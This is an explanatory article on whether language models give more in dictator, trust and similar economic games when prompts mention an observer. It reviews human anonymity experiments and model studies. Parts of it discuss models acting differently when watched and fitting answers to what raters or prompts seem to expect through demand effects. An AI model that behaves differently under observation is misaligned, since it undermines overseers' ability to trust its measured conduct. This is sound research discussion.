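# Do language models behave differently in economic games when told they are being watched?

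## The games and the competing explanations

Economic games are short exercises in which players decide what to do with a sum of money under fixed rules. Economists use them to measure generosity, trust and cooperation. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have been giving the same games to large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Human players often give more when somebody can see or judge their choice. Few experiments directly test whether a model's answers shift in a similar way when its prompt mentions an observer.

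One of those few comes from Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*. They asked two versions of ChatGPT to divide $100 with another player, who receives whatever the model decides. They then repeated the game with the sentence "The game host hands you $100" added to the prompt, and called this version "witnessed". GPT-3.5-Turbo, the older model, gave more on average with the extra sentence. GPT-4 gave exactly half either way.

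GPT-3.5-Turbo's extra giving could come from the implied audience, from the hint that the $100 is a gift, or just from the change in wording. A reader learns from the sentence that a host exists and provided the money, but has to infer that the host stays to watch. Distinguishing these explanations requires some knowledge of the games and how a model plays them.

### Four games

The division of $100 is a dictator game. One player, the dictator, chooses the split, and the recipient has no say. A dictator who cares only about money keeps everything. Because the recipient cannot refuse or retaliate, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, treat any gift as non-strategic, motivated by generosity, fairness or concern for the other person. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, the recipient can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing, so a generous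 offer may just be caution. An onlooker complicates the dictator game in a similar way, because the onlooker's reaction might matter to the dictator.

In the trust game, an investor with $100 sends some of it, say $50, to a trustee (Mei and colleagues use the term "banker"), and the experimenter triples that amount to $150. The trustee then decides how much to send back. If the trustee returns $75, the investor ends with $125 and the trustee with $75. If the trustee returns nothing, the investor ends with $50 and the trustee with $150. The amount sent measures trust, mixed with some altruism and willingness to take risks, while the amount returned measures reciprocity and fairness.

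An observation cue can affect the investor and the trustee for different reasons. An investor who learns that the whole game is public may send more because a watched trustee seems likelier to return money, even if the investor isn't concerned about their own image. Fairness is also less clear for the trustee than for the dictator. When a $50 investment grows to $150, two repayments could reasonably be considered fair: $75, which is half the total, or $100, which is the original $50 plus half the profit. In experiments by Mei and colleagues, GPT-4 moved from splitting the profit evenly to splitting the total evenly as the investment grew.

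In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and never meet again. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) give each player 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). But if both defect, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this paradox as the reason for studying cooperation with this game.

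The public goods game creates the same tension within a group. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives models a version in which four players each hold $20 and choose how much to put into a common pot. Every player then receives half of the pot's total. If all four put in everything, the pot holds $80 and each player gets $40. If one player keeps the $20 while the other three put in everything, that player ends with $50 and the others with $30 each. Each dollar contributed costs the giver a net 50 cents and brings the other three players $1.50 in total.

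### How a model plays

A chat model's input has two parts: a system prompt, which sets a role or general instructions, and a user prompt, which gives the task. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the system prompt to tell the model that it is a decision maker paired with another player, and the user prompt to ask how many dollars out of $100 it will hand over, as a single integer. Mei and colleagues instead kept the default system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." No real money is involved, so a model "gives" $40 by printing the number 40.

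The same prompt can produce different numbers on different runs, because the program draws each token at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how spread out that distribution is. If the model assigns token i a raw score z_i, the probability of choosing it at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose a model is choosing only between "50" and "30", and "50" scores one point higher. The model prints "50" about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 88% of the time at 0.5, and every time at 0. Because answers can vary at temperatures above 0, researchers sample repeatedly. Mei and colleagues ran each game in 30 separate sessions at a temperature of 1.

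The thirty sessions are repeated draws from one model, which, as Mei and colleagues point out, is closer to asking one person the same question thirty times than to asking thirty people. More draws help estimate more precisely how that model responds to that exact prompt, but they don't show how other models would respond, or how the same model would respond if the request were worded differently.

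Small changes in wording or answer format can change how models play these games. Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator instructions and ran each ten times, because results from a single phrasing might be misleading. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the sum was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin". Wang and colleagues replaced an open question with a list of 21 possible amounts and saw a significant change in 55% of their comparisons across four models. Comparing a prompt that mentions an observer with the same prompt minus that sentence therefore gives only weak evidence about the effect of observers. A better control replaces the observer sentence with one of similar length and tone that doesn't mention anyone watching.

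Some experiments also assign a persona, a character for the model to adopt. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* changes only one word of the prompt, describing the decision maker as either "generous" or "selfish". Wang and colleagues tried fourteen personas, including an elderly assistant and a mathematician, and found significant shifts in 35.7% of 280 comparisons. Personas matter here because some, such as a public figure, imply an audience even when the prompt doesn't mention one.

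The kind of model also matters. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model, or chat model, by training it further on requests and good replies, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, human raters judge the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and training pushes the chat model towards outputs with high predicted scores. Reasoning models receive additional reinforcement learning that trains them to work through intermediate steps before answering. Jung and colleagues report that instruction-tuned models tend to keep cooperating with partners who exploit them, while reasoning models lean towards the immediate payoff. Reasoning models also seem more likely to make explicit calculations about reputation, because they can write them out before answering.

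### Why giving might rise

Start with an explanation that fails. An other-regarding preference means caring about what the other player receives, whether or not anyone sees the choice. Mei and colleagues estimate such preferences for ChatGPT with a function that contains only the two players' payoffs. In one version, a dictator who gives away g dollars out of 100 gets utility

U(g) = (b√(100 − g) + (1 − b)√g)²,

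where b is the weight on the dictator's own money. With b = 0.5 the best choice is to give $50. With b = 0.6 it is to give about $31. A host in the room changes neither player's payoff, so the best gift is still $31. A model whose choices followed this function would give the same amount in both versions of the prompt, apart from sampling noise.

That argument holds only if the added sentence changes nothing else. The wording "hands you $100" may change something else, because people can hold different views about sharing a gift and sharing their own money. Apart from that possibility, a rise in giving needs a further explanation, and there are four main candidates.

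Image concern means valuing what an observer will think of the chooser, apart from any later payoff. In the formula, it would be an extra term for the observer's approval, with a weight of zero when nobody watches. Psychologists can ask people about pride or embarrassment, but for a language model the claim can only be that the output depends on what the described observer would approve of, even when that observer can do nothing about it. If so, giving should fall when the observer in the prompt admires hard bargaining.

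In the strategic reputation explanation, a player behaves well when watched because the observers may later reward or punish the behaviour. If this explanation holds for a model, its output depends on the consequences described in the prompt, and the effect of being watched should vanish once the observer has no further part in the game.

Experiments do not always separate image concern from strategy. Jung and colleagues say they measure image concern, and they define an observability effect as the rate of cooperation in public minus the rate in private. But in the public prompt, they tell the model that future opponents will see its choice and that its reputation score will change. A purely selfish player who believed this would have reason to cooperate. The difference is a valid measure of the total effect of publicity, but it doesn't show how much of that effect comes from image concern.

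A norm cue is wording that brings a rule such as "share equally" to mind, whether or not anyone is watching. The dictator game has an unusually clear rule. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports how appropriate people find each possible gift. The estimated rating is −0.75 for giving nothing, rises to 0.18 for giving 4 units, and then jumps to 0.78 for the equal split at 5. The equal split is rated highest whether the dictator is a human or a language model.

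The norm-cue explanation does not require a model to represent an observer. Text about hosts, witnesses and public decisions may often appear near text about fairness, and a model trained on both could choose fairer amounts after reading such words. *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* cites earlier work in which exposure to a sentence structure made models more likely to produce it again. This shows that some features of a prompt's wording can carry over into a model's output, though not that words about observers make its choices fairer. Game prompts can contain norm cues by accident. Wang and colleagues list neutral wording among the principles of good experiments, yet in their public goods prompt the common pot pays for a "water cleaning project".

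The remaining possible explanation is a demand effect, a change in behaviour that comes from guessing what the experimenter wants or expects. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a human dictator game in which giving rose when the economist Pablo Brañas-Garza added "Note that he relies on you" to the instructions. That sentence could equally be a norm cue, and only a further test could distinguish the two explanations. An experimenter who mentions a witness when the game doesn't require one gives a similar hint about what they want.

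Demand effects deserve particular weight for chat models because RLHF rewards answers that raters like, and guessing what the user wants usually helps a model produce them. Wang and colleagues also say that heavy alignment training can make a model fit its output to what the prompt seems to expect. They argue, however, that models are less likely than people to report untruthfully, since nothing suggests that a model has interests to hide. That may be right, but a demand effect can occur without a motive if training has strengthened the link between hints in a prompt and answers that match them.

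The same training blurs the distinction between private and observed choices. Raters see every answer they score, including answers to prompts that promise anonymity. A model may therefore have learned to give the presentable answer in all conditions, in which case an observation cue would have little effect. Einwiller and colleagues list "over-reliance on fairness as a safe or normative answer" among the possible reasons why most of their models choose an even split. GPT-4's unchanging $50 is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with an other-regarding preference with b = 0.5.

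### The model itself, or the model as a stand-in for people

Researchers put models into these games either to study AI or to use AI to study human behaviour. The subtitle of *AI Behavioral Science*, by Mei, Xie and colleagues, names both purposes. Researchers studying AI want to know what a model will do, since it may soon negotiate or allocate money for someone, and no choice is correct in advance. When the model is used to simulate people, researchers judge its accuracy against human data. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) takes this second approach, as does *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), which describes models as "neither sentient nor intentional" but still treats bringing their play closer to that of people as worthwhile.

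The meaning of an observation effect depends on whether the model is simulating a person or acting as itself. A model told to play a typical person should give more when the prompt mentions a witness, because typical people often do. This would show that the model predicts people accurately, but not how it behaves when it handles money as itself. A model that splits evenly in every condition is a poor simulator of people, though it may be admirably consistent as an agent.

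The wording of the prompt often shows which question an experiment can answer. In one of their two case studies, Wang and colleagues ask the model to act as "a human decision maker", which invites imitation; in the other, they keep the helpful assistant role. The scoring can also make it unclear which question is being answered. In the Turing test of Mei and colleagues, a computer draws one choice from the model and one from a human player and checks which is more common among humans. A model that always made the most common human choice would never lose, even without the variety of real players. The study's witnessed dictator game used the default assistant prompt, so it is evidence of how ChatGPT itself behaves, and only indirect evidence of how well it could predict a person's choices in front of a witness.

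## How human experiments separate image from generosity

A person who gives away $5 out of $10 may care about the recipient, or may just not want to look greedy. The gift looks the same either way, so economists keep the payoffs fixed and change what other people can learn about the choice. But hiding a choice usually changes something else as well.

### Hiding the choice from the experimenter

In a standard laboratory dictator game, the players never learn each other's names, but the experimenter can still see who gave what. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, suspected that dictators care about being seen by the experimenter. They might worry that the laboratory won't invite them back if they give little (strategic reputation). They might also not want the experimenter to think they are greedy (image concern).

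Hoffman and colleagues therefore ran a double-blind game, in which neither the recipient nor the experimenter could connect a gift with a giver. Each session had 15 people in one room and 14 in another. One person in the first room was a paid monitor. The other 14, the dictators, took turns carrying an envelope to the back of the room and opening it inside a large cardboard box. Twelve envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper. The dictator pocketed any ten of these twenty items and sealed the rest in the envelope, so every returned envelope felt equally thick. The other two envelopes held only blank slips, so a recipient who found no money couldn't tell whether the dictator had kept it all or never had any.

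Of the 36 dictators across three sessions, about two-thirds gave nothing, and 84% gave no more than $1. Two gave $5, and one gave $9. Bohnet and Frey report in *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games* that only 21% gave nothing in an earlier $10 game with ordinary anonymity.

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that giving in these games mostly reflects concern about what others might think or do. The results are consistent with that, but the double-blind procedure removes strategic reputation and image concern together, so we can't tell from the drop in giving which of them mattered.

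Hoffman and colleagues also got very low giving when the experimenter could see everything. A current-events quiz decided who would be dictator, and the experimenters told the high scorers they had earned the role. They also presented the game as a sale, in which the dictator named a price and the buyer had to accept it. Only 4% gave $4, and nobody gave $5. The difference from the double-blind results was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.09). People may feel entitled to keep what they have earned, whether or not anyone is watching. Telling them they have earned an advantage may also hint that they should use it, which Hoffman and colleagues gave as one reason for running the double-blind game.

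Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, review other cases in which giving changes but the audience doesn't. In one experiment, by John List, the dictator had $10 and the recipient $5, and about 70% of dictators gave something. When List added the option of taking $1 from the recipient, the most common choice became giving nothing, though only 20% of dictators took the dollar. Giving nothing looks less mean when the dictator could have taken money instead. Dictators may care about this because of what an onlooker would think or because of their own standards, and List's experiment doesn't distinguish the two.

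### Anonymity in smaller steps

In 1996, Hoffman, McCabe and Smith weakened the anonymity one step at a time. EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games*, a page in an online economics handbook, describes four versions. The first used the original double-blind procedure. The second dropped the monitor and the all-blank envelopes, so if every dictator kept everything, the experimenter would know what everyone had done. In the third, the experimenter opened each envelope at a desk and recorded who had given what. In the fourth, the least anonymous, dictators filled in a form and collected their money from the experimenter in person.

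Offers rose along this sequence, as the researchers had predicted, but most differences between individual versions were not statistically significant. Only one step lets the experimenter see a previously hidden choice, so the overall trend is weaker evidence about the effect of observation than it first appears.

Strict secrecy does not always make people selfish. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1999) report in *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games* that more than 60% of their double-blind dictators kept everything. Bohnet and Frey also made it impossible for anyone, including the experimenter, to know a dictator's choice, but only 28% of their 39 dictators kept everything. The dictators, first-semester economics students in Zurich, divided 13 Swiss francs (about $10) with someone else in the same classroom and gave away 26% on average. Bohnet and Frey had expected the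 classroom setting to make students slightly more generous. They also cite work by Gary Bolton and colleagues, who found no support for the idea that the experimenter's knowledge matters and attributed the differing results to differences in the written instructions.

Bohnet and Frey were interested in what happens when the players can identify each other. In one version, recipients told the room their names, where they came from and their hobbies, but could not tell which dictator had decided for them. The 25 dictators gave 52% on average, and 16% of them gave exactly half. In another version, each dictator and recipient stood up and looked at each other in silence for a few seconds. Those 18 dictators gave 50% on average, and 71% of them gave exactly half.

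Average giving was about the same, but when the recipient could recognise the dictator, most dictators gave half, the amount hardest to call unfair. Sympathy for the recipient doesn't explain this clustering, because it was absent in the version where dictators knew more about the recipient. Image concern could explain it, but so could strategic reputation, since the students would keep meeting each other for the rest of their course.

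In an experiment that combined anonymity, earned money and high stakes, dictators kept everything 97% of the time. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017) later went to the opposite extreme, filming dictators in a shopping mall, with their permission, to show them on the Internet. Offers were high compared with other experiments, and a fair number of people gave away the whole sum, though a fair number also kept everything.

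### Paying to avoid the game

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, let dictators choose between playing an ordinary $10 game and leaving with $9. If the dictator left, the recipient got nothing and never learned that there had been a game. Across two studies, about one-third of participants were willing to take the $9.

A dictator who cares only about the two payoffs should not leave with $9. A selfish dictator could stay and keep all $10, and a generous one could stay, keep $9 and give the recipient the $1 that leaving forfeits. Capraro and colleagues list the exit option among the results that preferences over money alone cannot explain. Leaving makes sense if the dictator cares about what the recipient will find out.

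Another possible explanation is that people simply found the decision unpleasant. Dana and colleagues tested this with a private version in which the recipient would never learn of the game, even if the dictator stayed and played. Hardly anyone paid to leave. The decision was just as awkward and an experimenter was still running the session, so the recipient's knowledge most likely explains the difference.

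That knowledge could still matter to the dictator for two reasons. A recipient who learns that somebody kept the full $10 may think badly of that person, and a dictator who wants to prevent this is concerned about their image. The recipient may also feel let down, and the dictator may want to spare them that. This would be kind but also rather self-serving, since the recipient would surely prefer the money.

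In *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, Li and Cox compared trustees in a trust game whose betrayal the investor would discover with trustees whose betrayal would stay hidden. The payoffs were identical, but more trustees defected when the investor wouldn't know. Li and Cox attribute this to concern that the investor would feel hurt by the betrayal, rather than concern for reputation.

People avoid requests outside the laboratory too. Wang and Camerer's *Allocators are more prosocial when affected agents can visually eavesdrop* describes a study of shoppers who saw a charity collector at a store entrance. About a third walked an extra 70 feet on average to use another door. In a similar study in Alaska, shoppers stopped doing this when the temperature fell below 0°F, so people will apparently tolerate only limited discomfort to avoid being asked.

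### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid looking unfair by not finding out whether their choice harms someone. Dana tested this with Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang in 2007. Their dictators chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the open version, taking $6 left the recipient with $1, and taking $5 left them with $5. Many people took the $5.

In the hidden version, there was a 50% chance that the recipient's two amounts were swapped, so the $6 option might be better for both players. The dictator could click a button to find out for free. Anybody who cared about the recipient had a good reason to click, but many dictators didn't, and fair choices became less common.

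Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people choose fairly because they dislike appearing unfair, either to others or to themselves. A dictator who doesn't click to reveal the recipient's payoff can say "I didn't know" both to the recipient and to themselves. Other researchers later got the same result in a double-blind experiment, which suggests that the excuse works even when the experimenter cannot tell who used it.

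Laziness can't fully explain why people don't click, though it may explain some cases. In later experiments, many people were curious enough to look up the other person's payoff, but only after making an ethical decision, when the information could no longer make them feel obliged to give anything up.

### A utility function with an audience

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, put image concern into a formula. A dictator's utility is

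U(x, m, t) = F(1 − x, m) + t · G(x − ½).

The total prize is 1. The dictator gives away a share x and keeps 1 − x. The dictator's social image, m, is how much the audience believes that the dictator cares about fairness. F is the combined satisfaction from money and image, and it rises with both. G is the value of a fair outcome. It peaks at an even split, x = ½, and falls as the gift moves away from that in either direction. The weight that this particular dictator places on fairness is t.

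Only the dictator knows t, how much they value a fair outcome, so the audience has to guess it from the gift. A dictator with t = 0 doesn't care about fairness but may still give, because keeping everything would lower m, their social image. If nobody can see the gift, it can't affect m, and this dictator keeps everything.

The model also helps explain why many dictators give exactly half, while there is often a gap just below that amount. If people cared only about money and fairness, someone slightly less fair-minded than those who give 50% should give slightly less, perhaps 45%. With an audience, that person would keep an extra 5% of the prize but look less fair than everyone who gave half. For many people who would otherwise give just under half, the extra money isn't worth the damage to their image, so they give half.

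Andreoni and Bernheim tested the model by giving dictators a way to hide a selfish choice. Each dictator had $20 to divide with a recipient, but both players knew that a computer might override the dictator's choice and set the gift at a small fixed amount, such as $0. The recipient saw the amount but not whether the dictator or the computer had chosen it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this lets a selfish person hide. Suppose a dictator doesn't care about fairness, but would hate for the recipient to be certain that the dictator chose to keep everything. To the dictator, that would be as bad as losing $12. Without the computer, keeping all $20 is worth $20 − $12 = $8 to the dictator and an even split is worth $10, so the dictator splits the money.

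Now suppose the computer imposes a gift of $0 half the time. Out of 100 recipients, 50 get nothing because of the computer. If 15 of the 50 dictators who are free to choose give nothing, 65 recipients get nothing, and each can be only about 23% sure (15/65) that their dictator chose it. If the image cost shrinks in proportion, it falls from $12 to about $2.77, and keeping everything is worth about $17.23. Even if all 50 dictators kept everything, recipients could be only 50% sure. The image cost would then be $6, and keeping everything would be worth $14, still more than the $10 from splitting.

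A dictator who cared only about payoffs would make the same choice with or without the computer. In the experiment, fewer dictators split evenly as the computer became more likely to intervene, and more of them chose the amount it would have imposed. When that amount was $1 instead of $0, dictators shifted towards giving $1. This is good evidence of image concern, because a selfish person who didn't need to hide their choice behind the computer's would have kept the dollar.

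This evidence isn't conclusive. A recipient who knows that the computer often imposes $0 expects less money, so a dictator who hates disappointing people can also give less. Dictators might even take the computer's fixed amount as a sign that $1 is an acceptable gift.

### Pictures of eyes

A picture of eyes is a much simpler way to suggest an audience, and it cannot reward or punish anybody. If it raised giving, the cause would have to be an automatic response to feeling watched, or a reminder of a social norm. Giving rose modestly in early dictator games that used stylised eyes. Wang and Camerer note that many replications have since failed, including a trust game by Ernst Fehr and Frédéric Schneider, and that researchers may have left other null results unpublished.

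In 2013, Daniel Nettle and colleagues partly defended the effect, arguing that eyes make people more likely to give something, even if the average gift doesn't change. In 2017, Stefanie Northover and colleagues pooled the available experiments and found no reliable effect on either measure. The effect may still depend on circumstances. Wang and Camerer cite evidence that eyes have an effect when people see them for less than a minute, but not when they see them for several minutes.

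*Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger* (Lv, Zhang and Shen, 2025) reports an experiment that used imagined eyes instead of a picture. Participants spent a minute imagining a pair of eyes watching them, imagining a flower in bloom, or emptying their minds. Dictators then divided 100 tokens with a stranger. Those who had imagined eyes gave 43 on average, compared with 42 after the flower and 48 after the empty mind, and the differences were not statistically significant. In a second game, with 24 yes-or-no decisions about giving up money for charity, people who had imagined eyes said yes 14.2 times on average, significantly more than those who had imagined a flower (10.4) or emptied their minds (9.2).

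People who imagined eyes also reported feeling more watched than those who emptied their minds, but this feeling did not account for their extra donations. Lv and colleagues interpret this to mean that imagined eyes make people think of norms rather than worry about their reputation. But with only 162 participants split across three groups, a small contribution from feeling watched would be easy to miss. Before playing, all participants also had to say how watched they felt and imagine 30 people noticing their T-shirt, so even the comparison groups were thinking about observers.

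The comparison between strangers and charity is also weak. The dictator and recipient could chat online before the first game, and participants' bonuses depended only on the charity decisions. The published standard deviations for the gifts to strangers also match those for the T-shirt question to the second decimal in all three groups, so at least one set is probably wrong.

### A game that nobody knew about

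In a 2013 study, Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer tested whether people share money when they don't know they are in an experiment. At bus stops near a casino in Las Vegas, a man who claimed to be late for his ride to the airport gave each person $20 in casino chips. In one version, he mentioned that they could share the chips with another man at the stop, who was secretly working for the researchers. Nobody shared any of the chips.

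Other people at the bus stops knew they were in a study. The researcher handed them $20 in chips, six fake chips and two envelopes marked "KEEP" and "GIVE", then turned away while they divided the chips. The fake chips made the envelopes feel alike, so the researcher couldn't tell how much anyone had given. Many of these people gave something, unlike those who didn't know about the study.

The researcher couldn't see the split, so these people had little chance to impress him with a large gift. But an envelope marked "GIVE" makes the study's purpose fairly obvious. A norm cue or a demand effect could therefore explain their giving at least as well as image concern does.

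Nobody shared in the secret version, but that may simply be because sharing was harder than in a laboratory game. A person had to start a conversation with a stranger who had no particular claim to the chips, whereas in the laboratory the recipient has turned up for the same experiment and the instructions explain exactly how to give. The bus-stop study is therefore strong evidence that laboratory gifts depend on the laboratory setting, but weaker evidence that people give only when someone is studying them.

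### Letting the recipient watch the screen

In Wang and Camerer's experiment, participants picked one of two ways to divide money, such as 600 for themselves and 300 for another person, or 500 and 700. The amounts were hidden in boxes on a screen, and participants had to click on a box to see inside it. In the observed sessions, one of the recipients watched these clicks live through screen-sharing but could not see which division the participant chose.

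Choosers picked the option with the higher payoff for themselves 74.2% of the time in the unobserved sessions (66 participants) and 62.04% of the time in the observed sessions (62 participants). They also spent relatively more time looking at the other person's money when observed. This is the opposite of the strategic ignorance in the hidden-payoff game, likely in part because ignorance is a poor excuse when the other person can see the chooser refuse to look.

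Wang and Camerer explain the effect with guilt about expectations. In their model, a chooser's utility is

U = π_C + α · π_O + γ · min(0, π_O − E).

π_C is the chooser's money and π_O is the observer's. The weight α measures the chooser's altruism and is zero for a selfish chooser. E is how much the chooser thinks the observer expects to receive. The chooser feels guilt, weighted by γ, if the observer gets less than E. Suppose a selfish chooser can give up 100 to bring the observer another 200, and the chooser has looked at the 200 and so made the observer expect it. Keeping the 100 then produces guilt of 200γ, so the chooser gives up the money if γ is greater than 0.5.

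This is closer to a dislike of disappointing people than to a concern for image, though Wang and Camerer call it social image. The observer doesn't see the choice, so the design mostly removes the fear of immediately being judged badly for it.

The fall in selfish choices from 74% to 62% could also partly reflect less careful choosing, since a person choosing at random between two options would be selfish half the time. Wang and Camerer's estimates support this explanation. When choosers were observed, both their own payoff and that of the worst-off person had less influence on their choices, and the fitted model predicted those choices only slightly better than a coin toss. Some people probably did become kinder when watched, but others may just have been distracted.

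The table compares what each design can exclude with the explanations that survive it.

| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Double-blind envelopes | Wanting to impress the recipient or experimenter, as a reason for any gifts that remain | Whether lost gifts came from image concern or strategic reputation; effects of unusual instructions |
| Dictator and recipient see each other | Sympathy for a known person as the full reason for exact halves | Image concern or fear of later consequences |
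| $9 exit, with a private version | Preferences over payoffs alone; dislike of deciding as the main reason for leaving | Image concern or reluctance to disappoint |
| Hidden payoffs | A constant concern for what the recipient gets | Looking fair to others or to oneself |
| Forced choice by a computer | Preferences over payoffs alone | Lower expectations; the computer's amount as a norm cue |
| Pictured or imagined eyes | Reward or punishment by the eyes themselves | Whether the effect is real; automatic image concern or a norm cue |
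| Secret game at a bus stop | Giving because one is in an experiment | Awkwardness; a recipient with no clear claim |
| Shared screen | An immediate verdict on the final choice | Guilt about expectations; distraction |

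## What models give when no observer is mentioned

An observation effect is the difference between what a model gives when told it is being watched and what it gives when the prompt mentions no observer. People in dictator games give away about 28% on average, according to Christoph Engel's 2011 review. Language models usually give half, but the same model can give almost nothing when the sum, its role or the story around the game changes.

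### Half, or nothing

Einwiller and colleagues told eight models that they had $10 and asked them to divide it with another participant. Four date from 2025: DeepSeek V3 (the March version), Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. The others (Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B) came out in 2023 and 2024, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. Most models typically gave half, whatever the system prompt, amount or currency. When Grok, Gemini and Llama didn't split the money evenly, they often gave away more than they kept. Only Qwen tended to keep more than it gave.

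Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, ran 10,000 trials on each of ten 2024 models: GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3. Both players started with the same amount, and the dictator received an extra $10 to $100 to share. Most models gave either nothing or half. People varied more in Engel's review, where 36% gave nothing, 17% gave half, 5% gave everything, and the rest fell in between. Ma dropped every trial in which the model miscalculated the final payoffs. That removed about 4% of GPT-4o's trials but 95% of those from the smallest Qwen model, so the results for the weakest models come from an unrepresentative subset of their trials.

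*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, tested ten models that anyone can download. Mistral 7B v0.3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 date from 2024, and the rest from 2025. One prompt described a game between Player A and Player B and told the model it was Player A. Eight of the ten models offered between 44% and 54% on average. Gemma 3 offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick about 2%.

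Another prompt made the user the recipient by saying the pot "must be divided between us". If models gave more when that would please the user, offers should have risen. Maverick's rose to about 20%, but Mistral Small 3.1's fell from 44% to 16% and Mistral Small 3.2's from 51% to 29%. This is a weak test because the two prompts also differ in other ways (only the first mentions a "bargaining game"), but it gives no sign that models generally give more when generosity would please the user.

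### A formula for disliking unequal shares

Cook and colleagues describe these choices with a utility function that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. If the dictator gives away a share p of the pot, the value of that choice is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − β · max(2p − 1, 0).

The first term is the money the dictator keeps. The second penalizes ending up with more than the recipient, and the third penalizes ending up with less. A selfish dictator has α = β = 0.

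Cook and colleagues give an average α of about 0.42 for people. For a dictator with that α and a $100 pot, keeping everything is worth 100 − 0.42 × 100 = 58 and an even split is worth 50, so the dictator keeps everything. The fitted α for Phi 4 is about 1.48. Keeping everything is then worth 100 − 148 = −48, giving $30 is worth 70 − 1.48 × 40 ≈ 11, and an even split is still worth 50, so Phi 4 should split evenly.

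Each dollar given away costs the dictator $1 and narrows the gap by $2, so the best choice is to give until the shares are equal if α is above 0.5 and to give nothing if α is below 0.5. Under the formula alone, a gift of $20 or $30 is never the best choice. This matches the two clusters in Ma's data, but it means Cook and colleagues need random noise to account for the gifts in between. They describe the noise as small, but with the values they fitted for Phi 4, the model would choose exactly half in only about 42% of runs.

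They conclude that every model except Maverick shows stronger inequality aversion than people do, though they couldn't fit values for Gemma 3 because it always gave zero. Fehr and Schmidt used the letters for the two inequality penalties the other way round, so the human averages (0.42 and 0.49) may be swapped. The conclusion holds either way, because both averages are below all the fitted values for the models other than Maverick.

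A high α doesn't show why a model splits evenly. A model that prints "50" because that is the usual answer to questions about sharing would get the same estimate as one whose choices depend on what the recipient receives. Changing the story while keeping the payoffs fixed can help distinguish the two.

### Hiding the game

Cook and colleagues call this method prompt masking. In one version, a traveller returns from Japan with yen and can exchange them for their full value in dollars. An acquaintance wants to buy the yen, and the traveller can offer a discount of p. If the acquaintance refuses, the traveller still exchanges the yen at full value, so the discount is purely a gift, like the dictator's.

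Phi 4 Reasoning offered about 16% here, compared with 44% as Player A. OLMo 2's offer fell from 54% to 39%, but the ordinary Phi 4 still gave about half. In two versions about a landlord who can lower a tenant's rent, Phi 4 offered 16% and 6%. Both Llama 4 models gave nothing in the currency versions and in a version about a foreign-exchange trader. Gemma 3 was less selfish with masking, offering about 13% and 12% in the landlord versions but nothing as Player A.

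The models' written reasoning suggests that masking works partly because it makes them rely less on what they have learned about dictator and ultimatum games. Some models confused the two games even without masking. Phi 4's justification for offering 40% was that people commonly accept offers of that size, which matters only if Player A loses something when an offer is rejected.

However, masking changes more than the game's label. A currency trader has no obvious duty to give an institutional buyer a discount, and in one landlord prompt the model has to predict an offer, not make one. The low offers therefore don't prove that the models are fundamentally selfish, but they do show that an even split often depends on the model recognising the task as a sharing problem. A sentence about a host or a witness could affect giving in the same way, by making the prompt look more like a laboratory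 game.

### Roles and personas

Assigning a model a role can affect its behavior as much as changing the story does. When Cook and colleagues asked Mistral Small 3.1 to advise Player A, it recommended offering about 1%. They also told it that Player A wanted as many points as possible, so it may just have been following instructions. Einwiller and colleagues found that a longer system prompt, the one DeepSeek uses for its chatbot, made several models more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. A company's chat product may therefore have a different baseline from the same model without the company's system prompt.

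Detailed personas often had little effect. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional Americans, each with an age, job, home town and short biography. The assigned persona explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for each of the six other models. In Ma's older experiments, no assigned demographic or personality trait had a statistically significant effect on GPT-4o, but several did on Llama 3.1 405B.

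Ma also varied the relationship between the players, and one version comes close to an observation cue. Some prompts said the players were strangers who would not interact after the game, while others said they were strangers but "will meet each other after this game". The prospect of meeting significantly raised giving in nine of eleven models, including a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025 that Ma added as a check. Calling the players friends significantly raised giving in only seven.

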